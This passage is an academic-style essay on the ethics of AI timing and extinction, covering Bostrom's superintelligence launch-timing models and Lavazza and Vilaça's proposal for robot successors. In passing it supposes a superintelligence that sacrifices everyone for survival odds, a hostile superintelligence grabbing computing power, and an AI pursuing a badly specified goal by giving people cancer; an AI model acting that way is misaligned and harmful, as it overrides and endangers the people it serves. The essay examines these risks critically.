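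They do not say which side is right, because both have serious problems. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post that responds to their paper, treats decision theory as a tool that people can set aside when it gives bad results, since humans managed without it for most of their history. Someone who takes this view can reject Turchin's gamble without having a better theory to replace it. But they then need another way to decide how much of the universe to use for the search, because rejecting the gamble only rules out using all of it.

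### Comparing infinite futures

The arguments for fanaticism mostly concern finite prizes. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who accepts these arguments must almost certainly also prefer any chance of an infinite prize to any finite prize. But when prizes are infinite, expected value is no longer useful for making decisions.

A 50 per cent chance of an endless future and a one-in-a-trillion chance of one have the same expected value, because both are infinite. Spending nine-tenths of the universe on the search also has the same expected value as spending one dollar on it. On the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, philp joked that if Dyson's plan could give us an infinite future, then a £4 oat latte has infinite expected value, since it might keep someone alert enough to reduce existential risk. If almost every action has some chance of leading to an endless future, infinite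 expected value can't be a reason to choose one action over another.

A natural repair is to prefer whatever makes an endless future most likely, but this rule would require the civilisation to give up any finite good, including the lives of everyone now alive, for the slightest increase in that probability. A superintelligence that followed it would be extremely dangerous. Anyone who adopts Turchin's proposal would therefore have to limit what the AI may sacrifice for survival, and could not set that limit using expected value alone.

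An endless future could also be endlessly bad. One online reply to Turchin warned that working towards eternal life also makes eternal torture more likely. If a project raises the chance of both, its expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. This is true even if the good outcome is ten times as likely, because ten times infinity is still infinity. Wilkinson's donor example avoids this problem only because it leaves out endless misery.

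Pascal's critics have long asked which god to bet on, and Turchin's list raises the same difficulty. Under "dissolve the problem", he includes proving in practice that a benevolent and eternal God exists. If that has any chance of leading to eternal life, its expected value is infinite, the same as that of research into wormholes.

### Leaving the choice to better-informed successors

People alive today may not need to settle these questions. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects intelligence eventually to control the universe's future. Quoted in an article from IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, he calls the fate of the universe "a decision yet to be made", which our descendants will consider when the time is right.

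The dates mostly support waiting. Turchin would deal first with vacuum decay, then a Big Rip, and then heat death, in order of how soon they could come. Even if a Big Rip were coming in 20 billion years, a million years of study would use only 0.005 per cent of that time. Our successors would know far more physics and might understand infinite value better than we do. In his shorter online list, Turchin wrote that these successors will have completely different plans from ours. He made an exception for collider accidents, because those could destroy the universe this century.

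While a civilisation waits, more galaxies drift out of its reach. Turchin also points out that as the end approaches, a civilisation will become more certain about it but have less time to prepare. This is hardly a reason to hurry in the case of heat death, but it might be for a Big Rip, if preventing it required matter from very far away.

Leaving the choice open would still take some work now. If the first superintelligence gained lasting control with goals nobody could change, its designers would have made the decision for everyone who came later, whether or not they had considered the end of the universe. Instructing it to survive no matter what, or to use up all reachable matter as quickly as possible, would take the choice away from our successors. A more cautious version of Turchin's proposal would have the AI study how the universe will end, avoid experiments that might end it sooner,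 keep some resources in reserve and let later generations decide whether to gamble.

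## Bostrom on delay: does the argument call for building AI sooner?

While a decision is put off, stars burn out and galaxies drift beyond reach. Nick Bostrom estimated the resulting loss in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than about speed, even though the loss is so large that it seems to call for haste. More than twenty years later, he counted only people who are already alive and found that launching superintelligence fairly soon can be worth even a high risk of disaster.

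### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom started with the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed that it contains about 10¹³ stars. An advanced civilisation might get 10⁴² computer operations per second out of each star. A human mind needs about 10¹⁷ at most. The supercluster could therefore support

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated people at once. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

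Some readers will doubt that simulated people can be conscious, but Bostrom also gave a lower estimate that counts only biological humans. It assumes ten billion people around each star and comes to about 10¹⁴ lives lost for each second of delay. In both estimates the lost lives belong to people who will never exist, so the loss matters only on something like the total view.

These huge numbers are still a tiny share of what is at stake. Suppose the supercluster could support life for a billion years, or ten million centuries. A century's delay would then lose one ten-millionth of the total. A one-percentage-point increase in the probability that anyone gets there would gain a hundredth of the total, as much as a delay of 10 million years would lose. Bostrom said such a gain was worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since galaxies last for billions of years. The number of people per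 star doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally. He concluded that, for a utilitarian, maximising expected well-being comes down to minimising existential risk.

### The shrinking reachable universe

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, looked at how much of the universe a civilisation could still reach. By his figures, each year of delay loses about one part in five billion. Suppose a delay of t years raises the probability of a long future from p to p + 0.01. The delay breaks even when

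(p + 0.01)(1 − t/5,000,000,000) = p.

t is lowest, at 50 million years, when p is 99 per cent. If p is 50 per cent, the same percentage point is a bigger relative improvement, so t is about 98 million years.

Delay also wastes starlight, since a star like the Sun uses up roughly one part in ten billion of its life each year. Adding this loss to Ord's figure reduces the 50 million years to about 33 million, which hardly changes the conclusion. On Ord's figure alone, a century of delay loses one part in 50 million, and would be worth accepting if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.000002 percentage points.

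Cosmic endings are therefore a poor reason to hurry. Anyone who wants to rush because expansion is putting galaxies out of reach must care about the future people who would have lived in them, and so should care far more about whether there are any future people. Vacuum decay adds little urgency, even though it could come without warning. The upper limit on its probability is 1 per cent per billion years, or one in 100 billion each year, which is a twentieth of the annual loss from expansion. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could prevent vacuum decay.

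The comparison assumes that avoiding extinction now secures the long future, which some philosophers doubt. It also assumes that the delay makes AI safer and eventually ends. If a pause had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a permanent ban, and settling the stars required superintelligence, that chance would cancel out a one-percentage-point gain in safety.

Dangers on Earth are a better reason to hurry. If nuclear war, engineered pandemics and similar threats carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction each year, the expected loss from waiting is five million times what it would be from the loss of galaxies alone. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed this background danger against the one-off danger of launching AGI (artificial general intelligence). In this model, it is best to launch once another year of safety work would raise the odds of success by no more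 than the background danger would lower them. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would accept higher risks.

### The case for people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how soon humanity should launch a superintelligence that might prevent most of those deaths. He compares developing AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, while opponents often compare it to Russian roulette.

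The working paper uses a narrow person-affecting view, in which an outcome is better only if people alive today get longer or better lives. Bostrom puts their average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, based on a global life expectancy of about 73 and a median age of a little over 30. He then supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400 years.

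If x is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching now gives people more years than never launching as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The limit changes with the quality of life after the launch and with how much longer people live.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking if life is as good as now | If twice as good | If ten times as good |
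|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The calculation leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, and told a critic there that saying the model makes a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading.

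### How long to wait

To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Meanwhile people keep dying. If m₀ is their annual death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400) and k is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, his model implies that it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to

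(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, k is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6 per cent. A risk that starts at 20 per cent falls to that level in eight months, and one that starts at 50 per cent takes more than nine years.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
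| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A LessWrong reader spotted the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.

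It makes sense to wait only briefly if research is very effective, because the danger soon passes, or if it is nearly useless, because people would die waiting for improvements that never came. Waiting for decades makes sense only when research is moderately effective and the starting risk is high.

A bigger prize does little to justify launching AI sooner. An appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows that launching at once is best only below a certain level of risk, however good life after the launch might be. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, replacing a life of 1,400 years with an endless one raises that threshold only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent. In Turchin's gamble an infinite prize made the odds irrelevant, because the civilisation had to bet or give up the prize. In Bostrom's model people can still win the prize later, with better odds, and the only drawback of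 waiting is that some of them die first.

Other changes to the model matter more. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the basic model favours launching at once. If people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, they should wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, they should again launch at once. And if each extra year is worth less to someone who already has many, they should wait 4.4 years. Bostrom calls the general pattern of modest delays robust, and it is for risks that fall quickly. But when safety research is slow, the best launch date depends largely on how people value distant years of life.

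### Hurry, then pause

A more detailed version of the model separates the time before anyone can build AGI from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have a real system to study, and to slow down after they have solved the easier problems. In one scenario the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the next five years and 2 per cent after that.

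The best pause in these scenarios is often 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. Bostrom assumed that progress would slow down at exactly those times. The model supports pausing for as long as research is going well, but it can't be used to predict how long that will be.

If humanity could also choose how fast to reach AGI, the best plan is often to speed up first and pause later, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one example, AGI would normally arrive in 20 years, and the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year until then. The best plan in the model is to skip the 20 years, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. If AGI arrived on schedule instead, the best pause would be 3.6 months. Skipping the wait would bring superintelligence about 19 years sooner, but on Bostrom's assumptions the risk at launch would be about 10 per cent instead of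 5.

Two further variations favour flexibility over a fixed date. In the first, developers can test a system, launching early if it keeps passing and holding back if it fails. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In the second variation, treatments for ageing arrive without superintelligence, and people could wait much longer because fewer would die in the meantime.

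The best date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait for better odds. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore make the best date earlier.

Bostrom does not recommend any particular policy. He warns that a badly run pause could push AI development into military programmes or less cautious countries, tempt governments to cheat, or become a permanent ban. A company with a clear lead could avoid some of these problems by using that lead to take extra precautions, since its pause would end when a competitor caught up, but he notes that any such lead is currently only a few months.

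### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom's biggest omission is everyone not yet born. He calls the view that counts them "impersonal" and leaves it for later work, which he says "might never get done". He also sets aside infinite value, aliens and the moral status of digital minds, which make up much of what lifeboat proposals are about.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom tell any critic that he was only working out what a person-affecting view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis while postponing the other, and says the thought of policymakers reading it gives him nightmares. On LessWrong, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and forget the assumptions behind it. Bostrom agreed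 that this was plausible and said the same was true of much of his other work.

Some of Bostrom's wording can be read as a call to build AI sooner. On his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, though on LessWrong he calls this "plausible".

Häggström's other main objection is that the paper never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a risk, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of extinction in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom cites survey evidence on whether they would. Replying to a similar point from Kulveit, Bostrom said that a surgical patient makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can help whoever has to decide. But unlike a patient who chooses surgery,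 a company that launches a superintelligence risks the lives of people who have refused.

### Do existing people care about the future?

Kulveit also pointed out that a count of healthy years leaves out other things people want, such as for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours delay but concern for ageing parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis he had postponed. That seems too quick, because even a person-affecting view could give weight to living people's wish that humanity continue.

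One LessWrong reader calculated how much such a wish would lengthen the wait. The reader assumed a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, for which the best wait is eight months and life expectancy is 1,120 years. If people would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations, they should wait 11 years. Their life expectancy would still be 1,008 years, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 18.6 per cent. But about a quarter of the people now alive would die before the launch. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, the wait would be at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's basic table.

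Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, rejected the person-affecting premise. He called it "deeply sociopathic" to hold that extinction is fine so long as everyone alive has a happy life. He added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom had already told Kulveit that he was not claiming the view was correct. He saw it as a possible voice in a "moral parliament", in which a person unsure about ethics gives each theory some influence over the decision.

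They also disagreed about what societies value. Habryka pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste, where governments plan decades or centuries ahead. Bostrom thought governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than about every possible future person. He asked whether his earlier papers deserved the same criticism, since their impersonal view is even further from ordinary politics. Another commenter cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. All this suggests that most people care somewhat about the distant future, but it doesn't show how much. The 11-year result shows that even modest concern can change the answer.

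A different objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom could instead stand for the share of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. One reader noticed that the simple model would then approve a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that horrifying. Yet anyone who cares about future generations should find a 97 per cent chance of killing everybody worse, because the survivors of a partial disaster could have descendants. Bostrom answered that killing a random share of the population may be wrong in ways that allowing technology to progress is not, and that it would leave people with very unequal lives. The model includes neither of these reasons for treating the two cases differently.

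### Other outcomes and other routes to long life

In the basic model, people either live longer or die. A commenter called cousin_it thought a third outcome was likely, in which a few powerful people control the superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The formulas above have no term for this outcome, and if it is worse than death, the case for launching early gets weaker. Another commenter replied that the economic reason for servitude disappears once machines do all work better than humans, although cruelty and the desire to dominate might remain.

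Several readers asked why Bostrom says so little about other ways to avoid death. Better medicine might extend lives within decades, and cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) might let some people who die while waiting for AI benefit from it later. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a slower pace. He thought existing freezing methods might already be good enough, but hardly anyone uses them. He also thought progress against ageing had been slow. He calculates how much longer a delay would be justified if medicine improved, but never estimates how likely that improvement is.

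A reader raised a weaker technical objection, that if the advice today is to wait three years, people who repeat the calculation next year will also be told to wait three years, and the launch will never come. But in Bostrom's basic model, the rule is to launch when the risk falls to a fixed threshold, so each new calculation gives a shorter wait as long as research keeps reducing the risk. Bostrom does see a related danger in practice. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting, each new group may put off the launch again.

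### Why the two papers disagree about speed

Both papers weigh the safety gained by waiting against the losses waiting causes, but they reach different conclusions because they count different losses. Suppose only life after the launch matters and each year of waiting destroys a share h of it. By the same reasoning as before, it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to h/(h + k). The table applies this to a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, with Bostrom's 2026 result in the top row for comparison.

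| What waiting costs | Loss per year | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people who exist now | 1 in 40 | 18.6% | 8 months |
| Possible extinction from other causes, if the risk is 0.1% a year | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 29 years |
| Parts of the reachable universe | 1 in 5 billion | About 2 in a billion | 175 years |

The facts about AI are the same in every row. Someone who accepts all three calculations still has to decide whose lives to count. Bostrom had already said in 2003 that utilitarians with a person-affecting view should accept only a modified version of his conclusion.

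The last row assumes that research can keep cutting the risk by 10 per cent a year for 175 years. If progress stopped, further waiting would gain nothing on either view. But where waiting does help, the two views differ enormously on how much delay is justified. In the example of hurrying and then pausing, people got superintelligence 19 years sooner by accepting a risk of about 10 per cent instead of 5. On Ord's figures, avoiding those extra five percentage points of risk would justify more than 250 million years of delay.

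An advocate of speed therefore can't take the importance of the goal from one paper and the urgency from the other. On the impersonal view, the end of the universe matters a great deal, but a few decades of delay make little difference. On the person-affecting view, delay does serious harm, but people who live for another 1,400 years will be dead long before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. If they could live forever, the end of the universe would eventually affect them, but their reason to hurry would still be that they might die before the launch.

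## Lavazza and Vilaça: artificial successors as insurance against extinction

Humanity could die out long before the Sun does. In *Human Extinction and AI*, the philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose preparing for that by building robots that imitate people, so that something of value would remain if humans could no longer live on Earth. They see the robots as a fallback if people fail to stop a disaster, unlike writers who think replacing humanity would be good even without one. They don't discuss the end of the universe, and surviving the death of the Sun would require a further plan. But they examine what a machine could preserve of human beings, whereas Tipler and Kaku mostly assumed the answer.

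### Robots that imitate people

The argument has four steps:

1. Humans collectively have intrinsic value, because they are sentient, conscious and rational.
2. A slow disaster, such as runaway climate change or repeated outbreaks of incurable viruses, might make their extinction unavoidable.
3. If something of great value is about to disappear, people should try to rescue at least part of it.
4. AI-based robots could survive where humans could not, and could preserve part of that value.

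The disaster has to be slow because the robots would take time to design and build. A sudden nuclear war would leave no time for this, although people could keep a few robots ready. Lavazza and Vilaça also consider using advanced AI to stop the disaster instead, but they object that it might find a remedy too late to apply it across the whole planet, and that some viruses might have no cure.

They model the robots on the one in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot companion to take the place of her seriously ill daughter if the girl dies. Some robots would likewise each observe a particular person and learn to reproduce their posture, voice, knowledge, tastes and affections. They would receive the person's memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, not through a brain scan. Other robots would draw on typical human experiences instead of copying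 an individual.

Lavazza and Vilaça think such robots would probably not be conscious in the way humans are. In that case, they concede, the robots would preserve only part of what extinction would destroy. But they could still treat one another well and keep acquiring knowledge. They might also bring conscious life back, either by starting again from chemicals or by speeding up the evolution of simple organisms.

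Only that last possibility would restore conscious experience, and it could take very long. Life on Earth took roughly four billion years to produce humans, and the planet has about one billion habitable years left, so robots starting from chemicals would have to make evolution at least four times as fast. Stored human cells, as in Kaku's seed, might shorten the process. But if Earth had become uninhabitable for all carbon-based life, the robots would first have to repair it or find another planet.

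The robots would also have to produce their own power, spare parts and computer chips. Lavazza and Vilaça themselves think AI is a long way from supplying its own energy, unless it can build high-performance robots from scratch. If machines could do all this in a ruined climate, they could perhaps also run sealed shelters that kept some people alive.

### Choosing what to pass on

Nobody could build billions of these robots, so someone would have to decide whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to prefer the young, exclude criminals, or favour artists and people with eventful lives because their experience is richest. All the robots would share some traits, presumably including rationality and an aversion to harming others. But a society of only kind and submissive robots might not do well, since getting along sometimes requires toughness.

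Lavazza and Vilaça expect people to disagree about which traits the successors should have, so they would let a machine-learning system choose. It would look for the traits that best express the value of life on Earth and suit the new environment. Experts would train the system under worldwide supervision, and people could vote beforehand on whether to rely on it.

This moves the disagreement to an earlier stage without settling it. Someone has to label the good examples or define the rewards that a system learns from, and people who disagree about which traits are good will also disagree about those choices. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, a reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) accept that no neutral standpoint exists and that machine learning can't guarantee successors much better than us. They still hope it could speed up moral progress.

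The philosopher Émile Torres made a harsher criticism in a footnote that objected to "digital eugenics" and cited the original paper. Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, points out that Torres uses this term for people who want to do away with biology altogether, whereas the paper considers successors only for cases where extinction is imminent and irreversible. That is a fair answer to the charge as Torres defines it, but it doesn't address the separate worry that a small group, or an algorithm, would decide which human traits deserve to continue.

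### Kahane on being alone in the universe

Lavazza and Vilaça draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane to explain how much extinction would matter. *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (Kahane, 2013) rejects the common idea that humanity is unimportant because the universe is so large. Pain is just as bad in a vast empty hall as in a closet, and nearly all of the universe is empty. We could be insignificant, however, if there were many other beings whose lives also had value.

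Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, sets out the argument formally. In outline:

1. How important something is within a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the total intrinsic value there, compared with other things.
2. If only one thing in the universe has intrinsic value, it makes all the difference to the value of the universe.
3. Life on Earth has intrinsic value.
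4. Therefore, if nothing beyond Earth has intrinsic value, life on Earth is as important as anything could be.

The conclusion depends on whether we are alone, which nobody knows. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, show why the number of stars doesn't settle this. In their example, nine conditions must all hold before a star produces a civilisation, and the probability of each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use the average, 0.1, for every condition, a star has a one-in-a-billion chance. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of it having none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we pick each probability at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time, because a few very low values are enough to make civilisations extremely rare.

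They then did the same with published estimates of the real factors, such as the share of habitable planets on which life begins. This gave a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They consider the published estimates overconfident, especially about how easily life begins. Allowing for more uncertainty would make it more likely that we are alone.

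These figures apply only loosely to Kahane's argument, because they concern detectable civilisations. An alien species with the mind of a mouse would also have intrinsic value, so Earth is less likely to have the only sentient life than the only civilisation. The universe may also extend far beyond the part we can observe, and if it is infinite, other civilisations probably exist somewhere.

Kahane's views give the successor plan mixed support. He says it isn't especially important that the beings who matter are human, which leaves room for successors. But he thinks value on Earth comes from sentience and intelligence, and he accepts that if we are alone, even toads have great cosmic importance. Toads can presumably feel, so a planet of them might have more value than a planet of brilliant but unconscious machines. Lavazza and Vilaça recognise this difficulty and say Kahane would probably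 regard unconscious successors as valuable only as a means to something else.

The case for the plan doesn't depend on our being alone in the universe. Kahane holds that something's intrinsic value doesn't depend on what surrounds it, so human extinction would destroy just as much intrinsic value whether or not we are alone. If we are alone, that loss would be a larger share of the universe's total value, and our existence would also have whatever extra value comes from being rare.

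### Prevention or insurance

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on the original paper, Erler (2024) argues that effort spent on successors might do more good if spent on preventing extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, reply that people can do both, and that the successors are for a case in which prevention has already failed. But money and researchers are limited, so people would still have to decide how to divide them between the two.

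Suppose a programme to build successors would have a 50 per cent chance of working and would preserve a tenth of what is valuable about humanity. If humanity went extinct, the programme would on average preserve 5 per cent of that value. Spending the same money on prevention would be better if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than a twentieth, for example from 1 per cent to below 0.95 per cent. The size of the risk doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies the benefits of both options. Prevention would have to cut the risk by more than half if successors preserved everything of value, but any reduction would be enough if they preserved nothing.

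The insurance also works poorly against one of the main threats, a hostile superintelligence, which could block the creation of successors. Erler cites Bostrom's view that nearly any superintelligence would seek more computing power, which the successors would need too. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of successors might defeat a hostile superintelligence. Erler answers that a friendly AI strong enough to protect the successors should also be able to protect humans. This is probably right in most cases, but a network might defend a few data centres and still fail to stop an engineered virus from killing eight billion people.

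Lavazza and Vilaça noted that a superintelligence might destroy humanity but not try to prevent successors, or might itself count as a kind of successor, since humans would have made and trained it. Erler says that a plan that works only if the hostile AI happens to allow it is not satisfactory insurance. He also doubts that such an AI would be a worthy heir. In the usual scenarios, it is a powerful tool without consciousness that pursues a badly specified goal, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure quickly.

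In their reply, Lavazza and Vilaça say that an AI built to prevent extinction could also go wrong. They are right, but that risk is a reason to work on AI safety before relying on either plan. Their insurance makes more sense against threats that cannot deliberately interfere with it, such as climate change or a natural pandemic.

Erler concedes that thinking only about prevention would be irresponsible, because nobody can be sure it will always succeed, and that it may be wise to consider some fallback. But he still objects that this particular fallback might preserve very little.

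How much an artificial successor would preserve depends on whether it could continue a particular person's life and whether it would be conscious.

| | The successor is conscious | The successor is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| It continues a particular person | That person survives | The person may survive in some sense, but with no experience |
| It continues nobody in particular | There are new lives of value, but nobody alive today survives | It has value mainly as a tool that might bring conscious life back |

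As with Kaku's seed, whether particular people survive matters on a person-affecting view but not on the total view.

### Could a successor be one of us?

Lavazza and Vilaça appeal to psychological continuity, the theory that a person survives through their memories and other mental states. Erler uses the version that the philosopher Derek Parfit developed in the 1980s. Parfit started from direct connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief. A person is strongly connected from one day to the next if they have at least half as many of these connections as nearly everyone has over a day. Continuity is an overlapping chain of these strong connections. A woman of 80 may remember almost nothing about being 8, but she is continuous with that child because each day of her life was strongly connected to the next.

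A robot that learned by imitation would probably fall short of this standard. It would have the memories that the person it imitated had recorded or told someone about, but people never share most of what they think, intend and remember. Two people with very different private thoughts could leave similar records, so the robot couldn't work out what was missing.

Uploading might preserve far more, because a detailed enough scan could capture memories that the person never mentioned. Lavazza and Vilaça set uploading aside as too difficult. As with Tipler's resurrections, the original and the copy could both be alive. Parfit accepted that one person can't be identical to two, but he argued that survival matters because of continuity, not identity, and a person could have continuity with both. Replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial ones would avoid creating a duplicate. Anyone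 who thinks a person is a living human organism will reject all of these methods.

Psychological continuity doesn't require an unbroken stream of consciousness, which people don't have anyway, since they sleep. Erler concludes from this that if a belief or a memory is just a state with a certain function, such as guiding what someone says and does, an unconscious machine could have it. A person could then survive human extinction as a machine with no conscious experience.

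That might even be good for them, if some things, such as knowledge, friendship or getting what they want, are good for people regardless of how they feel. Erler doesn't find these assumptions fully persuasive. He asks how many of us would want extra years in a state like sleepwalking, even if we became superb pianists or finished a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. Most people would probably refuse, which suggests that these goods lose much of their value without experience.

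In reply, Lavazza and Vilaça agree that an AI that blindly followed orders and lacked consciousness "would not preserve the value that human beings have". They now put more weight on the hope that successors could create new forms of conscious life. This makes the plan more plausible, but most of the benefit would then depend on a later project that might fail.

### Could a successor be conscious?

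Many people who think machines could be conscious are functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Pain, for example, is the state that injuries cause and that makes a creature try to escape them. Computationalists add that running the right computation is enough to fill these roles, whatever the machine is made of.

In a well-known argument for this view, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, so they go on saying that they see colours and feel pain. If their consciousness faded gradually, they would be badly wrong about their own experience while still reasoning normally. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. Chalmers found both unlikely and concluded that the person would stay conscious.

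Lavazza and Vilaça accept that this is conceivable but think it may never be technically possible. The argument also gives little support to the idea that their own robots would be conscious, because it concerns a machine with the same internal organisation as a brain, and a robot that learned by watching someone would copy only the outward behaviour. A functionalist could say, without contradiction, that the brain of chips is conscious and the imitation robot is not.

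Others think consciousness depends on biology. In 2025 the neuroscientist Anil Seth defended a view of this kind, arguing that a brain can't be divided into hardware and software as a computer can. Brain cells constantly use energy, repair themselves and help keep the body alive, and he suspects that experience grows out of this activity. A simulated brain might feel nothing, just as a simulated storm doesn't make a computer wet. If Seth is right, the chips in Chalmers's example might not be able to replace neurons without becoming living cells themselves. But nobody has shown that experience requires metabolism, and the fact that every known conscious being is alive doesn't prove it.

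As a compromise, Lavazza and Vilaça suggest successors that combine electronics with brain organoids, small clusters of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. This might satisfy someone who thinks consciousness requires living cells, but on a planet uninhabitable for carbon-based life, the organoids would need protection from the same conditions that had killed humanity.

### Testing for consciousness

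Before relying on artificial successors, people would want to know whether the successors were conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss the ACT, a test that the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed in 2017. An examiner asks a machine, for example, whether it thinks of itself as more than its physical body, and how it understands reincarnation, out-of-body experiences or swapping bodies. The test is based on the idea that these notions come easily only to a being that has experiences of its own.

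Language models learn from enormous amounts of text in which humans discuss consciousness. As Lavazza and Vilaça note, advanced models could easily pass the test unless their developers limited what they learned. Schneider and Turner had planned to prevent this by withholding information about consciousness from the machine before the test. That would be very hard to do with artificial successors, whose purpose is to inherit human culture. As a robot got better at imitating people, its answers would reveal less about whether it felt anything.

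The same problem affects the original paper's idea of giving the robots limited lifespans to see whether they try to postpone death. A robot trained to behave like a human might do so whether or not it felt fear. Lavazza and Vilaça also cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4's choices and personality scores closely resembled those of human participants. This supports their claim that successors could act like us, but it isn't evidence of whether they would have experiences.

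A different approach is to examine how a system works inside. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers drew up 14 indicators of consciousness from leading scientific theories. One is a workspace with limited capacity that makes selected information available to the whole system. The group judged that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. They assumed functionalism, so their method won't persuade anyone who shares Seth's doubts.

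The theories themselves are also unsettled. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published a direct test of two of them, based on brain recordings from 256 people. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity towards the front of the brain when an image disappeared, which the researchers mostly didn't find. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchronisation among areas at the back while the image was visible, and they didn't find that either. If global workspace theory is right, suitable software could be conscious on an ordinary computer, whereas integrated information theory implies that such a computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it ran.

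Some newer experiments test whether a model's reports about itself are accurate. In October 2025 Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic described inserting the pattern for a particular concept into a model's internal activity and then asking the model whether it noticed anything unusual. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This is better evidence than an ordinary conversation because the model couldn't have learned the answer from its training text. But it shows only a limited and unreliable ability to monitor internal states, which a system might have without any conscious experience.

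Erler concludes that the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious, and that the proposal therefore gives people a reason to study how to build and recognise conscious machines. That research is risky because a conscious robot could suffer. Someone planning for extinction could mistakenly leave behind machines that feel nothing, or create ones whose lives are miserable. People would have to judge this before they died out, since there might be no conscious being left afterwards to correct a mistake.

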